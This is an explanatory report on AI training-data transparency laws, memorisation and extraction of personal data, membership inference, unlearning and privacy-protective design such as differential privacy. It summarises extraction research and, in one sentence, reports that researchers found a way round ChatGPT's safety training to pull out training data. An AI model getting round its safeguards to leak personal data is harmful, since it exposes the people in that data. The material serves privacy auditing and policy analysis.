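The EU's AI Act is one of two newer laws that deal with training data directly. It requires developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The template for this summary covers the types and sizes of data and lists of sources, including scraped websites and user data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

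Companies were slow to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found no qualifying summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and public projects, and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored the five documents on up to 242 criteria, such as whether a field was complete and whether a reader could understand it. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, which suggests that the template is workable.

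Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether the developer trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It also left out the section on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be its legal summary.

By the time enforcement began in August 2026, the large companies had started to publish summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found 39, but about a third of those it looked for were missing. Publishing a summary is only a modest improvement if few people can find it. The researchers say they had to stumble upon the pages containing Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about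 the AI Act.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can now demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but left these powers in place, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But the Office may not use them on training summaries soon. Just before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office was expected to begin with priorities such as safety and security.

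California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including whether the data contain personal information. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI published a short summary that touches on all 12 topics, and Anthropic published a more structured one.

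xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that revealing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the law asks only for general facts about a product and that xAI has not named a single secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard the arguments on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the duty to publish remained in force.

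Even if California wins, the summaries will not tell people whether a model was trained on their data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the aims of such laws with what they require. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by stating that its datasets include personal information. To learn whether their records are included, people would need to submit a name or a document and get a yes or no answer. No current law requires developers to offer this check, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be costly and could expose a company's methods.

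They also doubt that anyone will check the summaries. AB 2013 does not make any specific agency responsible for enforcing it. California's attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using personal or copyrighted data may face far more expensive lawsuits, so disclosing too little could cost less. The state's justice department has since asked for money to monitor compliance.

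American food labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI, give some reason for this pessimism. In 1994 regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

### Does disclosure give anyone power?

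In *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* (2022), the legal scholar Sylvia Lu argues that technical complexity and trade secrecy together shield AI systems from oversight, and that the GDPR does too little about it. She proposes mandatory disclosure about algorithms, combined with whistleblowing systems. Whistleblowers would help with checking because employees may know whether people consented to the use of their data, which an outsider cannot tell from a finished model.

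In an earlier article, *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lu proposed using American securities law for this purpose. One advantage is that securities law already has a regulator and penalties for false statements. But investors mainly want to know about risks to their money, and a practice that harms people outside the company may be good for its profits.

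Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a more basic objection in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018). They argue that transparency can let people see what an organisation does without giving them the power to change it. They add that it can even help to conceal things, if an organisation releases so much material that nobody finds the important part. Chatbots illustrate the first problem. A user who learns that her chatbot trains on chats by default, and looks for another, will find the same default at the other large American developers.

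Cofone argues that consent cannot cover inferences or effects on other people, a criticism that applies even to a perfect privacy notice. He would rather make companies liable for exploiting data than ask users to study what companies do with it.

These objections apply most strongly to disclosure addressed to users, who have little time and few alternatives, and less to disclosure that other people read. King and colleagues needed the companies' policies to show that default training had become the norm, and on that basis they recommended that legislators require an opt-in. Publicity can also force a change without a new law, as when OpenAI stopped making shared chats searchable after a public outcry. But that practice was embarrassing and easy to understand, and few entries in a training summary are likely to be either.

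Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy. A bank that published the payment size that triggers a fraud check would teach thieves to stay just below it. xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources would tell rivals which data to collect. But these reasons justify less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. Fraud prevention justifies hiding the threshold from the public, but not hiding from customers that the bank buys their location data. And rivals would learn little if a developer disclosed that it trains on users' health questions, since they could do the same with their own users' chats.

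Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should receive the information. A bank can show its fraud rules to a supervisory authority in confidence without revealing them to fraudsters, and the Court of Justice took a similar approach to disputed trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Lu's proposal would be more convincing if it gave detailed records to a body that could question and penalise the company, and gave users a short explanation they could act on. That body would still need staff who could understand the records, and Shen and colleagues report that California's state government has little expertise in AI.

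## Can outsiders test what personal data a model has learned?

Public summaries leave people unsure whether their own records went into a model, but an outsider could test the finished model. They could try to get it to reproduce personal data, which is called extraction, or use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the training data. Both methods are much easier for researchers who already know what the developer trained on, but for most commercial models, nobody outside the company has that information.

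### Why models retain some text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct next token more likely. Most sentences resemble millions of others, so the model can predict them fairly well without retaining any one. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it reliably only by retaining it. A phone number that appears once in the training text usually has little effect, but if it appears on fifty web pages, training makes much the same adjustment fifty times.

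The French data protection authority, the CNIL, lists warning signs of memorisation in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), including duplicated records, data about unusual people, and models with many parameters relative to their training data.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts early work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. Carlini's later work found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage is repeated and the amount of context in the prompt. Milad Nasr and colleagues then extracted gigabytes of training data from several models and found a way round ChatGPT's safety training, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).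 *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training passages.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition by training pairs of models on almost identical text. One model in each pair received extra passages, including made-up biographies with names and birthdays, which the researchers inserted up to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole dataset. Models memorized a password more strongly when it appeared once in a small dataset than when it appeared once in a large one. Models could also forget details that appeared only early in training.

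Wei and colleagues therefore suggest that developers dilute sensitive data with more text and place it early in training. This may well reduce leaks, but it does not give a developer a legal basis for using the data.

### How much personal data comes out

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the public training data of the Pythia models. They gave each model the text that preceded a detail in the original document and checked whether the model reproduced the detail exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but no more than 5% of the phone numbers.

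This method shows what a model has retained, but a stranger would rarely have the start of the document. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test that requires less prior knowledge. Researchers prompted GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times without naming anyone. On average, its replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked every address against that data, because a model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one.

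A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar ones written after its training data ended. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be correct predictions rather than memorised text. For 50 tokens the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long exact match is much better evidence of memorisation.

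Most contact details are shorter than 50 tokens, and Subramani and colleagues report no comparison with details the models had never seen. A phone number is hard to guess, but many email addresses contain the owner's name, which may be in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) scores prompts for such clues. One model with 560 million parameters reproduced no more than 17 email addresses exactly in any one language, mostly after prompts with strong clues. Pythia may therefore have memorised fewer email addresses than it completed.

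A model can also memorise a passage that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared the probability that the open model Llama 3.1 70B assigned to *The Da Vinci Code* with the probability it assigned to a later book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Failing to extract a passage is therefore no evidence that it was absent from the training data.

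All these models are open, and most are small by today's standards. Leading commercial models probably have more parameters, which increases memorisation, but they also train on more text, which makes each record a smaller share of the training data. Their percentages could therefore be higher or lower.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data, without needing the model to reproduce it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed an early version for models that sort records into categories. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, and the mere fact that someone is included in such data can be sensitive.

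For a language model, the test usually measures the probability the model assigns to a text and flags the text if that probability is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training records the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Even a low false-positive rate can mislead. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 forum posts, of which 5%, or 500, were in the training data. Her test catches 10% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 50 of the 500 posts that were in the data and 95 of the 9,500 that were not. The chance that a flagged post was really in the training data is

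50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 34%.

If half the posts had been in the training data, the same test would be right about 91% of the time when it flagged one. To interpret a positive result, the investigator therefore needs a good estimate of how many of the posts the developer used, which the developer may be keeping secret.

Real tests often do worse than the one in this example. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of training for a small version of OLMo 2, using the developer's published data and settings. They paired documents by subject, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair into the training data at random. The developer's own model, which had been trained on neither document, gave them an almost perfect comparison. Even so, the test detected only 3.8% of documents that appeared once in training, at a 1%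 false-positive rate. If 5% of the candidates had been in the training data, 17% of positive results would be correct. Tests without a comparison model detected at most 1.6%.

The results were better for some kinds of text. The test identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. It identified about 79% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

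The researchers could also detect whole collections much more reliably than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. A forum's operator might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive, even if no member could show that the developer used her post. But the operator would need a close comparison model and similar posts that were definitely not in the training data.

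Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained more than 4,000 comparison models and measured how often the test scored a random training record higher than a random outside record, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Under normal training conditions, the figure stayed below 70%. Changing only the order of the training data could also reverse the test's result for a single record.

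Of the 1,000 records that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 713 had been in that model's training data. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A test can therefore find signs that a model was trained on a record even when the model is very unlikely ever to reveal it.

Newer tests identify training data more accurately, especially for fine-tuned models, which developers train further on a smaller dataset such as a company's customer records. On one dataset, the method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified 19.8% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier method. If 5% of the records tested were in the training data, a positive result would still be right only about half the time. Tests are also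 getting easier to run. The one in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs no specially trained comparison model.

### Why a positive result is not proof

These calculations assume that the investigator knows the test's false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that she cannot know it for a large commercial model. To measure it, she would have to train the same kind of model without her record, many times, and count how often the test still flags the record. She cannot do this because she does not know what else was in the training data and could not afford the computing.

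Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by running the test on texts published after the model's training data ended. But newer texts mention newer events, so the test may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones. Using unpublished drafts creates a different problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because the name appears so often in reviews, news stories and fan sites.

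*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical court dispute in which an auditor accuses a company of using someone's record to train a model. The company responds by showing that the test also flags similar records the company never used. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased text may also keep sensitive information without matching the original. A person could therefore be right that a model learned about her illness but misidentify the document it learned from.

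The experiment by Banaei and colleagues supports part of this argument. After they added scientific papers to the training data, the model also assigned higher probabilities to papers that were not in that data. This general increase was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of including a particular paper. Without carefully matched papers for comparison, an outsider could easily mistake one effect for the other.

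But the experiment also suggests that the objection is weaker when developers publish their data and methods. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the perfect comparison, and the researchers would have needed 14 matched pairs instead of 13 to detect a collection. Outsiders could not train such a model without the developer's data and methods.

A simpler option for a supervisory authority is to demand the training data and search it for the person's name. The search could miss passages that refer to the person without naming them, and it would not show what the model had retained.

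### Planting markers in advance

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add random markers, often called canaries, to their data before publishing it. For example, a website could add a random nine-digit number to each page before anyone copies it. Later, the site would measure the probability the model assigns to the real number and compare it with the probabilities of other numbers the site could have drawn. If the model never trained on the page, the real number has a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. More generally, if the site counts a rank in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

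The site's operator needs no comparison model, because they know how they drew the number. But they must choose it at random, and it must not influence anything else on the web. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops hidden markers intended for use in court and reports that they remain detectable after someone paraphrases the whole text.

Markers have to be in the text before a developer collects it, so they cannot help people whose data developers already have. Most people also do not control the websites and databases that hold information about them. Patients, for example, would have to rely on their clinic to mark their records. Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as proof, which requires no preparation, but this will help few people if most private details are short and appear only once or twice.

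Developers, by contrast, use markers to estimate how much their own models leak. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that adding more markers can sharply increase memorisation. Markers that appeared late in training sometimes left stronger traces than markers that appeared far more often but earlier. This does not affect the guarantee against false accusations, but a developer's marker tests may be a poor measure of how well the model has memorised real patients' data.

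### When a model counts as anonymous

These measurements matter in European law because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, nobody can use the GDPR to have their data removed from it. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not process personal data. Its reasoning, as summarised in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), was that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to particular people.

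The EU's regulators took a different view that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost and the time it takes.

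The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. A model that reveals one address in a thousand fails the test, because the likelihood is not insignificant for the person who lives there. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear would presumably pass the part of the test about queries, but the developer would still have to rule out direct extraction.

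The Opinion also gives developers a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully but can show that it then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

However, the company has to support its claim with documents, and if an authority cannot confirm the claim from those documents, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. This avoids much of the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, because people whose data were used do not have to prove anything about a model they cannot inspect. But the evidence will always be incomplete, since passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test.

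The CNIL requires developers in France who train a model on personal data to analyse the risk that the data can be extracted from it. In most cases, including for a language model trained on uncleaned web text, it expects the analysis to include the results of simulated attacks. In one of its examples, a hospital uses medical reports to fine-tune a model trained on public text. Simple attacks extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital may then assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or test this with stronger attacks.

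Developers should also repeat the analysis as attacks improve. If personal data leak, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, depending on how serious the incident is. A developer that tested properly and could not have foreseen a new attack may escape liability. But developers may run these tests themselves, so the CNIL must be able to recognise weak tests.

### Removing a record, or only hiding it

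Suppose the clinic's AI supplier finds that its model has memorised a patient's message. Deleting the stored copy would not change the model. The supplier could train a new model without the message, but that is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if the message had never been in the training data.

The supplier must first establish what the model has learned about the patient. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats personal data in a model as links between a person, a property and a value, such as a patient, her medication and its name. A model might lose the exact wording of her message but still link her to the drug because her sister mentioned it on a forum. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the patient can help a company find the right data by providing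 extra details such as a username.

It is also hard to check whether unlearning has worked. The natural check is to compare the adjusted model with one trained without the message, but a supplier that had such a model would not need unlearning. Failing to extract the message proves little, and a membership test may be almost useless. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the message's influence remains. If her test catches 3.8% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 49%.

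Researchers can run better tests in the laboratory. Wei and colleagues released their models partly for research on unlearning, since the models without the inserted biographies show what successful unlearning should look like. Success on these models would make a method more credible, but it would not prove that the method had worked on the patient's message in a commercial model.

Many companies could more easily add an output filter, which checks each reply and blocks or changes those that contain personal data. A filter can prevent harm, especially if it stops a chatbot from giving out someone's address, but the address stays in the model. A filter that looks only for exact matches will miss slightly altered versions, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's output may do nothing to reduce the risk of direct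 extraction.

The CNIL nevertheless accepts that strong filters and access controls can sometimes take the use of a system outside the GDPR, even if the model inside it is not anonymous. The provider must show with simulated attacks that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, and users must not be able to access the model directly.

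## What can privacy-protective design achieve?

Privacy by design means choosing how to protect people's data before the product exists, rather than adding an output filter later to fix a problem. The clinic's supplier, for example, could have removed patients' addresses from the messages before training on them, or deleted each message once the doctor had replied.

### From seven principles to a legal duty

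Ann Cavoukian, who became the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed the idea of privacy-protective design in a 1995 report with Dutch colleagues and published it as seven principles in 2009. For example, companies should prevent violations instead of remedying them, and users should get the most protective setting by default. Her fourth principle, "full functionality", is that a product can protect privacy without giving up its other aims. Privacy commissioners from around the world endorsed the framework in 2010.

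The framework belongs to a broader approach called value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in the 1990s. Designers who follow it consider human values at every stage of their work, including the values of people who are affected by a product but never use it. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga et al., 2020) later drew on the experience of privacy by design to set out nine similar principles for transparency.

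Engineers found Cavoukian's principles hard to apply. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium called the principles vague and proposed that engineers start with data minimisation, which they could at least translate into requirements.

Article 25 of the GDPR made privacy by design a legal duty in 2018. A controller must take suitable technical and organisational measures when it plans how to use personal data and while it uses them. By default, it may use only the data it needs for each purpose. This limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and how many people can see them.

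The duty is flexible, because a controller may consider cost and what current technology allows. It applies only to controllers. The clinic must therefore choose a protective AI tool, but its supplier doesn't have to design one unless the supplier is also a controller.

### Adding safeguards or collecting less

The supplier could encrypt the stored messages, delete patients' names, restrict which employees can read the messages, and then train on them as planned. That would satisfy a weak reading of privacy by design, in which a company keeps its product and adds safeguards. On a strong reading, the supplier would first have to ask whether to keep the messages at all.

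Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, defends a version of the strong reading. She begins with how hard it is to control data after they are collected. A supermarket that records purchases might promise to use them only for food coupons. To keep that promise, it would have to attach the restriction to every copy of the data and every inference from them, and then monitor all later uses, which is itself a kind of surveillance. Machine learning makes this harder, because a system that is forbidden to use race may infer it from purchases of hair products.

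Cohen therefore wants designers to interrupt the flow of data. She compares some of these limits to low-flow showerheads, which let through less water whatever the user prefers. Others would be "no-flow" rules, like a ban on importing plants that could carry pests. An AI assistant might delete each conversation when it ends, or be technically unable to pass health questions to the company's advertising system. Cohen thinks people need gaps between the records about them to have room to change and decide who they are.

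One objection is that such limits are paternalistic, because some users would happily trade their data for convenience. Cohen replies that a product built for seamless data collection also restricts what its users can choose. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how much data collection designers should allow. She accepts that doctors need detailed data to plan a patient's treatment and is much more doubtful about lenders, but she gives designers little guidance on the cases in between.

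Cohen also disagrees with Cavoukian about functionality. She wants fixed limits on convenience, so some products would have to get worse. A company that earns money from data has a reason to prefer the weak reading.

### What each technique hides, and from whom

Engineers have several techniques for protecting personal data, and each keeps different information from different people.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What remains exposed |
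|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Data the company never collects or soon deletes | Everyone, including the company | Anything the company can infer from the rest |
| Protective defaults, such as training switched off | Users' chats | The developers of future models, and those models' users | The chats the company still stores |
| Federated learning | Raw data on a phone or in a hospital | The company that coordinates the training | Traces of the data in the updates and in the finished model |
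| Sealed hardware | Data during processing | The company that runs the server | Whatever the program releases |
| Differential privacy | The contribution of any one record | Anyone who sees the results | Patterns about groups, and the raw data if the company holds them |

Data minimisation protects against the widest range of people, because nobody can leak, sell or subpoena a record that does not exist. It also requires companies that rely on data to give up more than any other technique does. Defaults take little work to implement and affect everyone who never opens the settings page, but they do not protect people mentioned by other users who allow training on their data.

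In the original form of federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, the training data stay on users' devices. For example, a phone downloads the current model for predicting the next word, calculates how the model should change to fit what its owner has typed, and uploads only that change. The server then combines the changes from many phones. Hospitals have used a similar arrangement to train models on one another's records, and banks have used one to detect fraud.

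A single phone's update can still reveal something about what its owner typed. Google therefore added secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only combined updates. However, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, acknowledge that phone owners could not check what Google's server was doing. They could inspect only the software on their own phones, and even that took a lot of effort.

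Google's new system, which Daly and colleagues describe, relies on sealed hardware. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a processor that shields data from the server's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The system works roughly as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its owner's data and ties them to that program.
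3. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to the published program.
4. The program trains the model and releases results to which it has added random noise.

Google already uses the system for its Android keyboard, and Daly and colleagues report faster training and more accurate models. But the training data now leave the phone, which the original technique was meant to prevent. Google's researchers redefined federated learning in 2024 around people's control over their data instead of where the computation happens. Google's staff see less than before if the hardware works, since they get only the noisy results, but if it fails, an attacker may reach the training data and not just updates computed from them.

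Daly and colleagues concede that current sealed hardware has known security limits. The key service enforces the deletion deadline only on a "best-effort" basis, and a company can keep secret some of the steps it applies to each user's data. The public log helps only if someone competent reads the programs in it.

Sealed hardware can protect conversations as well as training data. Companies have long encrypted prompts in storage and in transit, but a model normally has to process them in readable form (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The Canadian developer Cohere says its sealed service hides business customers' prompts from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Apple, Google and Meta run similar services for some phone features. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first system to extend this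 protection to its own AI chips.

The same protection can encourage a company to keep more user data. In September 2026 Google announced plans to give its sealed service, Private AI Compute, a lasting memory of users across their devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). On the weak reading this is good design, since an ordinary server would expose the same memories to its operator. Cohen would presumably ask why the assistant needs to remember so much.

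### What differential privacy guarantees

None of this prevents the finished model from memorising a patient's message. Differential privacy does limit that risk, by restricting how much any one record can change the result of a computation. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the usual definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

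Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The Greek letters are epsilon and delta. If delta is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. A small delta above zero allows for exceptions to that limit. Researchers often call epsilon the privacy budget, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained a model on a particular patient's record, which is odds of 1 to 99. If delta is zero, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At an epsilon of 1, the odds rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

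| Epsilon | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | Highest probability after a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

At epsilon 8, then, the guarantee still allows an attacker to become almost certain. The percentages are upper limits that hold against any attacker with any amount of computing power, and real attacks usually fall far short of them. Even against ordinary models, the best membership tests miss most documents that appeared once in training. A model at epsilon 8 may therefore resist every known attack, but that is an experimental finding, not something the guarantee ensures.

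The protected unit matters as much as epsilon. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If a patient's illness comes up in four sequences, their epsilons could add up to as much as 8 for her. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit.

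*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that everything a person contributes is easier to protect in federated learning, because each user's data are already on a separate device. The label "differentially private" means little unless the developer publishes both epsilon and the unit of privacy, as Google did for VaultGemma.

Differential privacy, even with a very small epsilon, would not help a job applicant whom a model marks as depressed, because she was never in the training data. It hides what each patient contributed but preserves the general link between speech and depression, which is all the employer needs. Researchers value this property because it lets them study a disease without exposing the patients.

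Cohen points out that learning about a population to prevent disease is different from learning about it to target people's psychological weaknesses, though the mathematics is the same for both. The makers of the hiring software could collect only the recordings they needed, train with differential privacy and run the model in sealed hardware. They would still be selling employers a way to turn away people with depression, so somebody has to decide separately whether that product should exist.

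### What private training costs

Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by modifying each training step. They calculate how each example would alter the model, cap the size of that change, sum the changes and add random noise. Large batches help because they make the noise small relative to the summed changes. For VaultGemma, Google used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps.

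When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. A Google engineer was still presenting it as the company's main example in a June 2026 talk (Sinha, 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*).

Google tried to extract about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data with 50-token prompts. It found no exact or close matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some text. VaultGemma's formal privacy guarantee makes this result more convincing than a failed extraction alone.

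The loss of ability was large. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 3 scored 61%, and GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, scored 48%. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. But Google puts VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Cavoukian's "full functionality".

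Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. A non-private Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, although it has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma on these topics, although the Wikipedia articles were all written after GPT-2's release.

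A second experiment helps explain the errors. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With epsilon at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The noise also spread the model's predictions over more words, which made wrong answers more likely.

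The experiment used a small, old model, but the difficulty comes partly from the technique itself. A training method that limits the influence of every rare record does so whether the record contains a patient's secret or a rare drug interaction that her doctor needs to know about. A clinic might therefore avoid a leak but get worse medical answers.

Many developers could lose less accuracy by starting with an ordinary model and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for two small Gemma models fine-tuned this way. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 79.6% at epsilon 8, and only slightly further, to 78.9%, at epsilon 3, which is a stronger privacy guarantee. On a task involving personal information, however, the smaller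 model lost almost five more points between epsilon 8 and epsilon 3.

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. A hospital could protect its own reports this way and still deploy a model that had memorised strangers' phone numbers from the web. Google's VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* questions whether developers who keep their model's parameters secret need to accept all the drawbacks of differentially private training. Such training protects against an attacker who holds the parameters, but users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, so it may provide more protection than these developers need. The argument is weaker for open models, which anyone can download, and it depends on nobody stealing the parameters of closed ones.

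### Agents that read mail and call tools

Privacy-preserving training does little to protect a secret that an AI agent finds in its user's mailbox, because the secret was never in the training data. Data minimisation is also harder, since the agent has to read the mail to answer it. Designers can instead limit what the agent passes on by checking whether each transfer of information fits the norms of its setting.

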